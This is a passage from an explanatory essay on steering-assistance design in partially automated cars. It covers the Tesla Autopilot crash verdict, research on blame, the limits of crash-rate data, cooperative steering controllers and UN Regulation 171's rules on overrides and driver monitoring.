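The accelerator mattered more to Tesla's defence. Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says* reports that Tesla blamed the driver entirely because he was pressing the pedal, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla also argued that no technology on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs replied that the system should have responded to the end of the road regardless of how he was driving. They showed jurors video in which the car's cameras had detected the edge of the road, the stop-sign markings, the parked Tahoe and a pedestrian.

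Tesla is still contesting the verdict. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case then went to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida. In July, the Chamber's coalition asked that court to reverse the judgment, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked it to do the same or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) describes another brief, which challenges only the punitive damages. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page.

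### Blame is a poor guide to causes

People tend to blame the driver even when they recognise that the driver could do little. Beckers and colleagues showed this in the 2022 experiment that Abbink cites against traded control. They asked 250 people to read a short story about a crash. In every version, a partially automated car drove successfully for a long time, then suddenly asked the driver to take over when a dangerous situation arose. The driver failed to take over, and the car crashed.

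The driver was attentive in one of the five versions. In the other four, she was distracted for either a few seconds or minutes, either by using the car's entertainment system or by her mind wandering. Readers rated her awareness and her ability to avoid the crash. They also rated how responsible the driver, the car and its manufacturer were, each from 0 to 100.

Readers blamed the driver by far the most. In the researchers' statistical model, the manufacturer's blame rating was about 56 points lower than hers, and the car's was about 65 points lower. Readers understood that a distracted driver is less aware of the road, and they rated less aware drivers as less able to avoid the crash. But this did not lead them to blame the driver less or the manufacturer more. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to use the entertainment system.

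The readers judged fictional crashes, and most rarely or never drove with partial automation. All the stories also involved a sudden request to take over, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would assign blame differently if the driver and the car had been steering together. The experiment is still a reason to be careful with phrases such as "driver error", which may express what people think a driver should have done without explaining why she did something else. The jury's 67 per cent is also a share of legal fault and doesn't measure how much of the crash came from inattention, a false belief or the car's design.

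In 2022, NHTSA wrote that a driver's misuse of a system does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes that misuse foreseeable. On this view, a driver can be at fault for looking away and the design can still have contributed to the crash. Drivers' own explanations may be unreliable, because those facing a lawsuit or prosecution have a reason to say they thought the car was in control.

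### What crash rates can and cannot show

We need crash rates to judge whether steering assistance causes more crashes than it prevents, but they are hard to calculate for partial automation. According to NHTSA, Tesla receives data from its cars over the mobile network, mostly only for crashes severe enough to set off the airbags or similar devices. Only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes in the United States set off an airbag. The car also needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send the data. Most of the other manufacturers NHTSA asked rely mainly on customers to report crashes, so they may hear about fewer for reasons unrelated to safety. NHTSA therefore did not rely on a simple comparison of crash rates between makes.

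Tesla publishes figures for how far its cars travel per airbag-type deployment, with and without its Autopilot technology. These figures have the same gaps, and comparing them also mixes the effect of Autopilot with the effects of where and when people use it. If drivers use Autopilot mainly on motorways, where crashes per kilometre are less common, cars using it will travel farther per deployment even if the system makes no difference.

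When a driver accidentally overrides Autosteer, it is off by the time the car leaves the road, so a researcher who counts only crashes with Autosteer on at impact will record the crash as ordinary manual driving. Counting every crash within five seconds of a switch-off would capture 43 of the 55 crashes mentioned earlier and could miss the other 12. The choice of cut-off therefore matters most for crashes in which the driver may have misjudged who was steering.

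We also can't calculate the risk of an accidental override from the 111 crashes. NHTSA's investigation covered about two million cars, but nobody knows how often their drivers switched off Autosteer by accident and took the wheel without crashing. If that happened a hundred thousand times, about one accidental override in 900 ended in one of these crashes. If it happened ten million times, about one in 90,000 did.

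Even with better data, comparing crash rates would not show whether confusion about who is in control causes crashes. A study that compares cars with and without lane keeping measures the combined effect of everything the system does, including its warnings, its corrections and any effect on the driver's attention. If the cars with lane keeping crash less, confusion may still be causing some crashes while the system prevents a larger number. Inattention may be the reason if they crash more. Comparisons of partial automation with manual driving have the same problem, and a study that pools several makes also mixes systems that steer together with the driver and systems that hand the steering back and forth.

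A software update could provide a cleaner test. If a carmaker changed its lane centering to stay on when the driver steered, and changed nothing else, researchers could compare the same cars on the same kinds of road before and after the update. They would need to know how far people drove with the system on, and to count every crash that followed an override, however long after. A fall in road departures would be good evidence that crashes had been happening because the system switched off when drivers steered. Researchers would still have to ask drivers what they thought the car was doing to find out whether confusion was the reason.

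## Which designs and rules could reduce the confusion?

Designers have two main ways to help drivers know who is steering. They can keep the assistance on while the driver steers and let her feel what it contributes, or they can have only the driver or only the automation steer at any given time and announce every change.

If the assistance stays on when the driver nudges the wheel, the nudge cannot leave the car unsteered, as nudges apparently did in the Tesla road departures. But the driver never gets a clear sign that she alone is steering, so she may leave too much of the steering to the car or misread a push from the wheel.

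Switching the assistance off gives her that sign, if she notices it. This design should prevent a mistake that Mueller and colleagues describe, in which a driver thinks the assistance is off and is surprised when the car steers. But if she misses the announcement, she may make the opposite mistake and wait for the car to steer when the assistance is off.

Designers could make the switch-off harder to miss by ending the cruise control at the same moment, so the car would start to slow down at once. But the car would also slow down every time the driver dodged a pothole, which would annoy her and could surprise the driver behind.

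Most lane-centering systems on sale mix the two strategies, according to *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, an article by researchers at the Swiss university EPFL and the Japanese steering manufacturer JTEKT. Usually, the driver and the car share the steering while the driver's torque stays below a set threshold. Above it, the assistance switches off, and it returns automatically when the torque falls. Shoji, Nakade and colleagues (2023), in *Pairdriver Steering Collaborative Control for Automated Driving*, explain that this works smoothly because today's assistance is weak and the threshold is low. A stronger motor would need a higher threshold, so the driver would be pushing harder when the resistance disappeared.

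### A wheel that stiffens near the lane edge

Designers who keep the assistance on must also decide how much force it should apply to the wheel. Zwaan's adaptive steering stiffens the wheel only when the car is about to leave the lane, so it does not resist a driver who is safely off-centre by choice.

The computer continually estimates how many seconds remain before the car would cross a lane line. It considers a range of turns the driver might make, so it gets one time for the left side and another for the right. With more than two seconds left, the wheel has its ordinary stiffness. Below two seconds, the computer adds stiffness according to this formula, where t is the time left:

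> share of the extra stiffness = 1 + cos(π × (t + 2) / 4)

The share is 0 two seconds before the line, 0.29 one second before it and 1 at the line, where the wheel is three times as stiff as normal. About 70 per cent of the stiffening therefore comes in the last second, which leaves the driver little time to interpret it.

One version of the system stiffens the wheel in both directions, so even a driver who notices her error and steers back towards safety may meet extra resistance. An asymmetric version stiffens the wheel only towards the nearby line, so extra resistance always means she is steering towards that line.

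*Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority* (Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2019) compared both adaptive versions with a permanently soft wheel, a permanently stiff one and manual steering. Fourteen people drove a simulator at 86 kilometres per hour through 16 bends, in a lane that alternated between 3.6 and 2.2 metres wide. In the narrow lane, the stiff wheel produced significantly larger opposing torques than either adaptive version. In the riskiest tenth of each drive, when the car was closest in time to crossing a line, safety margins did not differ significantly among the four assisted arrangements.

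They conclude that adaptive steering keeps the safety benefits of a stiff wheel with less conflict. But drivers with the soft wheel had similar margins, so the experiment detected no benefit from stiffness, though it may have been too small to detect one. In the narrow lane, the time left was also so erratic that the torque sometimes changed abruptly. The published results cover margins and torques, but not whether drivers understood why the wheel had stiffened.

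### Resistance that fades

The EPFL and JTEKT design does the reverse in its main setting, giving way as the driver steers more firmly. It has three functions:

1. **Interaction.** The computer measures the driver's torque and calculates how far it would turn an imaginary steering wheel. It adds that angle to the automation's own, and the motor steers to the total. If the automation wants 5 degrees left for a bend and the driver's push is worth another 3, the motor aims for 8.
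2. **Arbitration.** The computer estimates how stiffly the driver is holding the wheel and changes the resistance she feels.
3. **Inclusion.** If she moves the car far enough from its path for long enough, the computer changes the path to match.

Ordinary guidance treats the driver's push on the steering wheel as a disturbance to correct. A motor that corrects disturbances well is hard to steer against, but if it yields easily, it follows bends poorly. The interaction function deals with this problem by making the driver's push part of the motor's target, which the motor can then follow precisely.

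The researchers distinguish four types of interaction between driver and automation, and tested three. In "co-activity", the automation resists the driver with constant stiffness. In "collaboration", that stiffness falls as the driver stiffens her arms, and in "competition", it rises. Suppose a driver aims for 10 degrees left and the automation for straight ahead. Her arms have a stiffness of 0.2 newton metres per degree and the automation's is 0.1, so the wheel settles at 6.7 degrees left, with each side applying 0.67 newton metres. If the automation's stiffness falls to 0.03, as it might in collaboration, the wheel moves to 8.7 degrees and the opposing torque drops to 0.26 newton metres.

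The researchers tested the settings on a bench, where a driver steered a slalom while the automation aimed straight ahead. In collaboration, the driver felt resistance at first, then gradually gained authority. When the driver let go, the automation took over again. The researchers, who designed the system, consider this kind of backup suitable for Level 3 and above, but warn that it could encourage misuse at Level 2, where the driver has to stay engaged. Such misuse is the main risk of assistance that stays on.

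In a test car at the strongest competition setting, the automation resisted so hard that the driver could not move the car off its path. The researchers suggest using such resistance to prevent collisions. A separate controller would choose the setting based on the state of the driver and the traffic, but they left its design for later work. The choice of setting matters most for role confusion, because the wheel could give way to the driver on one occasion and resist on the next.

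The computer's estimate of how stiffly she holds the wheel is also rough, and the team had not checked it against drivers' muscle activity. *Human-Machine Shared Driving Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles Using Level of Cooperativeness* proposes a simpler measure. The computer multiplies the driver's torque by the automation's and adds up the result over a short period. The total rises when the driver and automation push the same way and falls when they push opposite ways. Neither measure distinguishes a confident driver from a startled one, which is the problem in emergencies.

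### Paths that follow the driver

Designers can also prevent conflicts by giving the automation a path that the driver would choose. Scholtens and colleagues' controller used a single path for all sixteen drivers. Their model of the average driver differed from the drivers' real average line by a mean of 4 centimetres in right-hand bends and 17 in left-hand ones. Marcano and colleagues found more generally that including a model of the driver reduces steering conflict, although researchers had tested few such systems in real cars.

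Inclusion instead adapts the automation's path during the drive. In a simulator, a driver changed lanes twice on a straight three-lane road. When the automation's path stayed in the original lane, the driver had to keep pushing the wheel throughout. When the path adapted, the driver pushed only to begin each change, then felt the wheel relax as the car settled in the new lane. The relaxing wheel is a useful signal that the automation has switched to the new path.

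Five people then made double lane changes in the test car at 60 kilometres per hour. They tried constant and fading resistance, each with and without an adapting path. Steering effort was highest with constant resistance and a fixed path, and lowest with fading resistance and an adapting one. Most of the reduction came from the adapting path. With the fixed path, drivers had to steer against the motor throughout each lane change.

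Steering was also smoothest with both features together, and significantly smoother than with constant resistance, whether or not the path adapted. But these differences would probably not survive a standard correction for comparing all six pairs of arrangements, and the team calls for a larger test. The researchers measured effort and smoothness, which can improve without the driver understanding her role any better. *The Haptic Link Enabling Driver-Automation Teaming*, a later paper on the same scheme, still presents more intuitive steering only as its authors' belief.

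An adapting path also makes a new mistake possible, because the driver may wrongly think the car has adopted her path. In the system that Shoji and colleagues describe, the driver only has to "hold, steer and release" the wheel. On a winding road, their test driver steered around roadworks for about six seconds while the automation stayed on and pushed lightly towards its own path. If a driver lets go during such a manoeuvre, the car returns to the automation's path. With inclusion, the car may instead stay where she has steered it, but only if she has steered far enough and for long enough. She cannot see either limit, so she may let go too soon, and the car would then steer back towards the roadworks.

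### What UN Regulation 171 requires

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets conditions for approving Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it. Some countries outside Europe also use UNECE's vehicle rules. The regulation's original text, in force since 22 September 2024, has different rules for different ways of intervening.

| What the driver does | What the original text requires |
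|---|---|
| Turns the wheel | Her steering takes priority, at a force of no more than 50 newtons. The system may stay active. |
| Brakes harder than the system | Speed control stops until she takes a separate action to resume it. |
| Accelerates harder than the system | She controls the speed, and speed control resumes afterwards. |
| Switches the system off | No other system may automatically begin continuous steering or speed control. |

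The regulation therefore permits cooperative steering without requiring it, so two approved cars can respond differently to the same nudge of the wheel. It is stricter about braking, so a driver who learns that the system continues after she steers can wrongly assume that it also continues after she brakes. The regulation's introduction recognises the general problem and calls for a common standard for displays, modes and ways of overriding the system.

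The steering limit of 50 newtons is high. It is about the weight of 5 kilograms hung from the rim, or roughly fifty times the force that switched off the motor in George and colleagues' traded version. It is also close to the push that most drivers failed to control during a false alarm in the first German emergency experiment, although that push was sudden and the regulation separately requires makers to allow for drivers' reaction times. But a wheel that meets the limit can still feel as if it is resisting the driver. The limit does rule out the EPFL and JTEKT setting that prevents the driver from overriding it at all, at least in Level 2 systems approved under this regulation.

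Makers must also "ensure mode awareness" and prevent overreliance. Displays must show whether the system is active or on standby, and drivers must be able to tell the system apart from any automated system that lets them stop supervising. Messages should encourage drivers to understand their tasks. However, makers demonstrate mode awareness by meeting the regulation's rules on information, warnings and driver monitoring, which does not show that drivers know what the car is doing. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson's redesigned display had a similar aim, but confusion was no less common with it.

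A status display that meets these rules can also leave the driver's share of the steering unclear. With cooperative steering, the display can accurately show "active" both when the system is doing nearly all the steering and when the driver is overruling it.

Regulation 171 does not cover every car with lane centering. A carmaker can still have steering functions approved under the older Regulation 79, even when the car also controls its speed, unless the carmaker declares them part of a system under Regulation 171. The United States does not apply either regulation.

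A first series of amendments to the rules became binding on 26 September 2025, after a six-month period in which no country objected (United Nations, 2025). Governments adopted a second series in June 2026, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. With the same six-month wait, the second series cannot take effect before late December.

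At a January 2026 meeting, China's representative asked for evidence that earlier versions of the rules were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The chair of the task force that drafts the rules replied that each new series of amendments adds uses for the technology and does not aim to correct safety deficiencies. The chair of the UN working party on automated vehicles said the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations.

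Crash reports may eventually provide some of that data. The regulation counts a serious crash as safety-critical only if the system or one of its features was on (including on standby) at the moment of collision. This would include a crash after the driver's steering put lane centering on standby, but it could exclude one after steering switched the system off.

### Watching the driver

Regulation 171 also requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Under the original text, if the driver lets go of the wheel, the car must prompt her to hold it again within 5 seconds, or within 10 if it can confirm that she is watching the road. It must escalate the prompt within another 10 seconds, and begin a safe stop at most 10 seconds after that. A driver who keeps watching the road could therefore have her hands off the wheel for 30 seconds before the car starts to stop. At 110 kilometres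 per hour, the car would travel about 900 metres in that time.

If a driver looks away, the first warning can come after five seconds. In most of the Tesla road departures with detailed records, the car crashed within five seconds of the override, so a warning would have come in time only if the driver had looked away well before touching the wheel.

The regulation counts looking at the dashboard as looking away. That makes sense for detecting inattention, but it limits how much a driver can learn from a status display. A driver who is unsure of her role has to take her eyes off the road to read the display, but she can feel a push on the wheel without looking.

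Carmakers can detect hands with a touch sensor in the rim or by measuring steering torque. The supplement to *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* explains that a touch sensor detects contact well but cannot confirm that the driver is steering. A torque sensor detects active steering but is less reliable at detecting when the driver has let go. It also encourages drivers to give the wheel the kind of tug that may have ended Autosteer in some of the Tesla crashes.

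Monitoring mainly addresses inattention. The Volvo employees who hit the object were looking at it, and some had their hands on the wheel, so these checks would have found little wrong. According to the regulation itself, current monitoring cannot directly detect that a driver is thinking about something else.

European rules now require monitoring more widely. According to Auto24's *Радикальні зміни від ЄС* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, all new cars in the EU must have a distraction warning from July 2026. Drivers can switch it off, but it comes back on whenever they start the car.

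Regulators are considering letting drivers keep their hands off the wheel for longer. An April 2026 draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars travel at up to 130 kilometres per hour on "highway-like" roads without asking the driver to hold the wheel. The working party amended the draft and sent it to a vote in November 2026. The change would make monitoring the driver's eyes more important. Drivers with their hands off the wheel would also lose the pushes that let them feel what the car is doing.

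### What the safety ratings reward

Euro NCAP and IIHS give credit for cooperative steering, which encourages but does not require carmakers to offer it. Euro NCAP measures how strongly the assistance resists the driver, and IIHS checks whether the assistance stays on.

Both tests are needed, because a system that switches off at the first touch is easy to steer against, while one that stays on may resist strongly. But a rating that favours low resistance could encourage motors so weak that drivers cannot feel them, which is de Winter's objection to haptic shared control. Testers could check for this by covering the display and asking drivers whether the assistance is on.

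IIHS has some evidence for rewarding cooperative steering. Its owner survey linked the design to what people said they would do. Mueller and colleagues also cite experiments in which drivers with their hands already on the wheel steered sooner and made smaller corrections, and a study in which drivers who had been driving hands-free drifted further from the lane centre when they intervened. This research supports keeping hands on the wheel more strongly than it supports the claim that drivers understand their role better when the assistance stays on.

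Cooperative steering will also have to handle more than lane keeping. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes-Benz is introducing MB.Drive Assist Pro, a driver-assistance system that helps from the start of a journey to its destination, in some Californian cities in December 2026. In city driving, a driver who pushes on the wheel could want more room, a different lane or a different street. A system that stays on has to infer which, and the driver has to know what it inferred.

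### The Autopilot recall

American regulators have dealt with the problem through Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023 for a software update. The update made warnings more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, and added checks on drivers' attention. It also suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed those checks.

These changes could help a driver notice which mode the car is in, but Tesla apparently kept the design in which steering turns off the assistance. Mueller and colleagues still classed Autopilot as non-cooperative in a survey that ran until March 2024. A driver who nudged the wheel would still have to notice that Autosteer had turned off.

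In April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened another into whether the recall update was enough, because updated cars had continued to crash and its preliminary tests had raised concerns. Tesla had also made part of the remedy optional and allowed drivers to reverse it. Further crashes alone do not show that the update failed, since it may have made crashes less frequent. But an optional remedy does little for drivers who wrongly believe they already understand the system.

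### Only two roles

A more radical solution is to offer drivers only two roles. In shared driving, the driver always steers and the car helps. In full delegation, the car drives, the maker takes responsibility and the driver can do something else. This would remove the role in which the car does nearly all the driving while the driver supervises and stays responsible. Victor and Tivesten's recommendation and Abbink's demand that makers take responsibility before drivers stop steering are both in line with this approach.

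The law is beginning to provide for full delegation of driving to the car. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that governments adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, to take effect in January 2027. At the January meeting on Regulation 171, Norway's representative worried that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car might bring Level 2 assistance too close to automated driving.

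Regulators would still have to define shared driving. If the car can steer through every bend without help, a driver with her hands on the wheel is supervising, even if the maker calls it shared driving. Regulators could require that the car need some steering from the driver, as the loose-rein version of the simulated horse did. Regulation 171 makes that difficult, because an active system has to keep the car in its lane up to a cornering acceleration that the maker declares. A maker who wanted the driver to contribute in ordinary bends would have to declare a low limit and sell a system that seemed less capable.

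Drivers can also confuse two roles in the same car, as half of those in Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson's study did. Even when a driver fully delegates the driving, the car will reach places it cannot handle, and the driver then has to take over. Sharing the steering for a while could make that change less abrupt. Van Dintel tested this with 30 people in a moving-base simulator. The car drove itself at 100 kilometres per hour while they did another task, then signalled them to take over 5 or 7 seconds before it reached its limit. Each person drove once with a system that returned all the steering immediately and once with a system that kept guiding the wheel after they intervened.

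With guidance, drivers held a steadier course but left less room when passing obstacles. The opposing torques were also larger in the more urgent takeovers. The guidance probably contributed to both problems, because it took a fixed four seconds to move its target from one lane to the next. A driver who spent two seconds of a five-second warning looking up and taking the wheel would have three seconds left to swerve, against a motor still guiding her through a slower lane change. Van Dintel recommends more research on guidance whose path can adapt.
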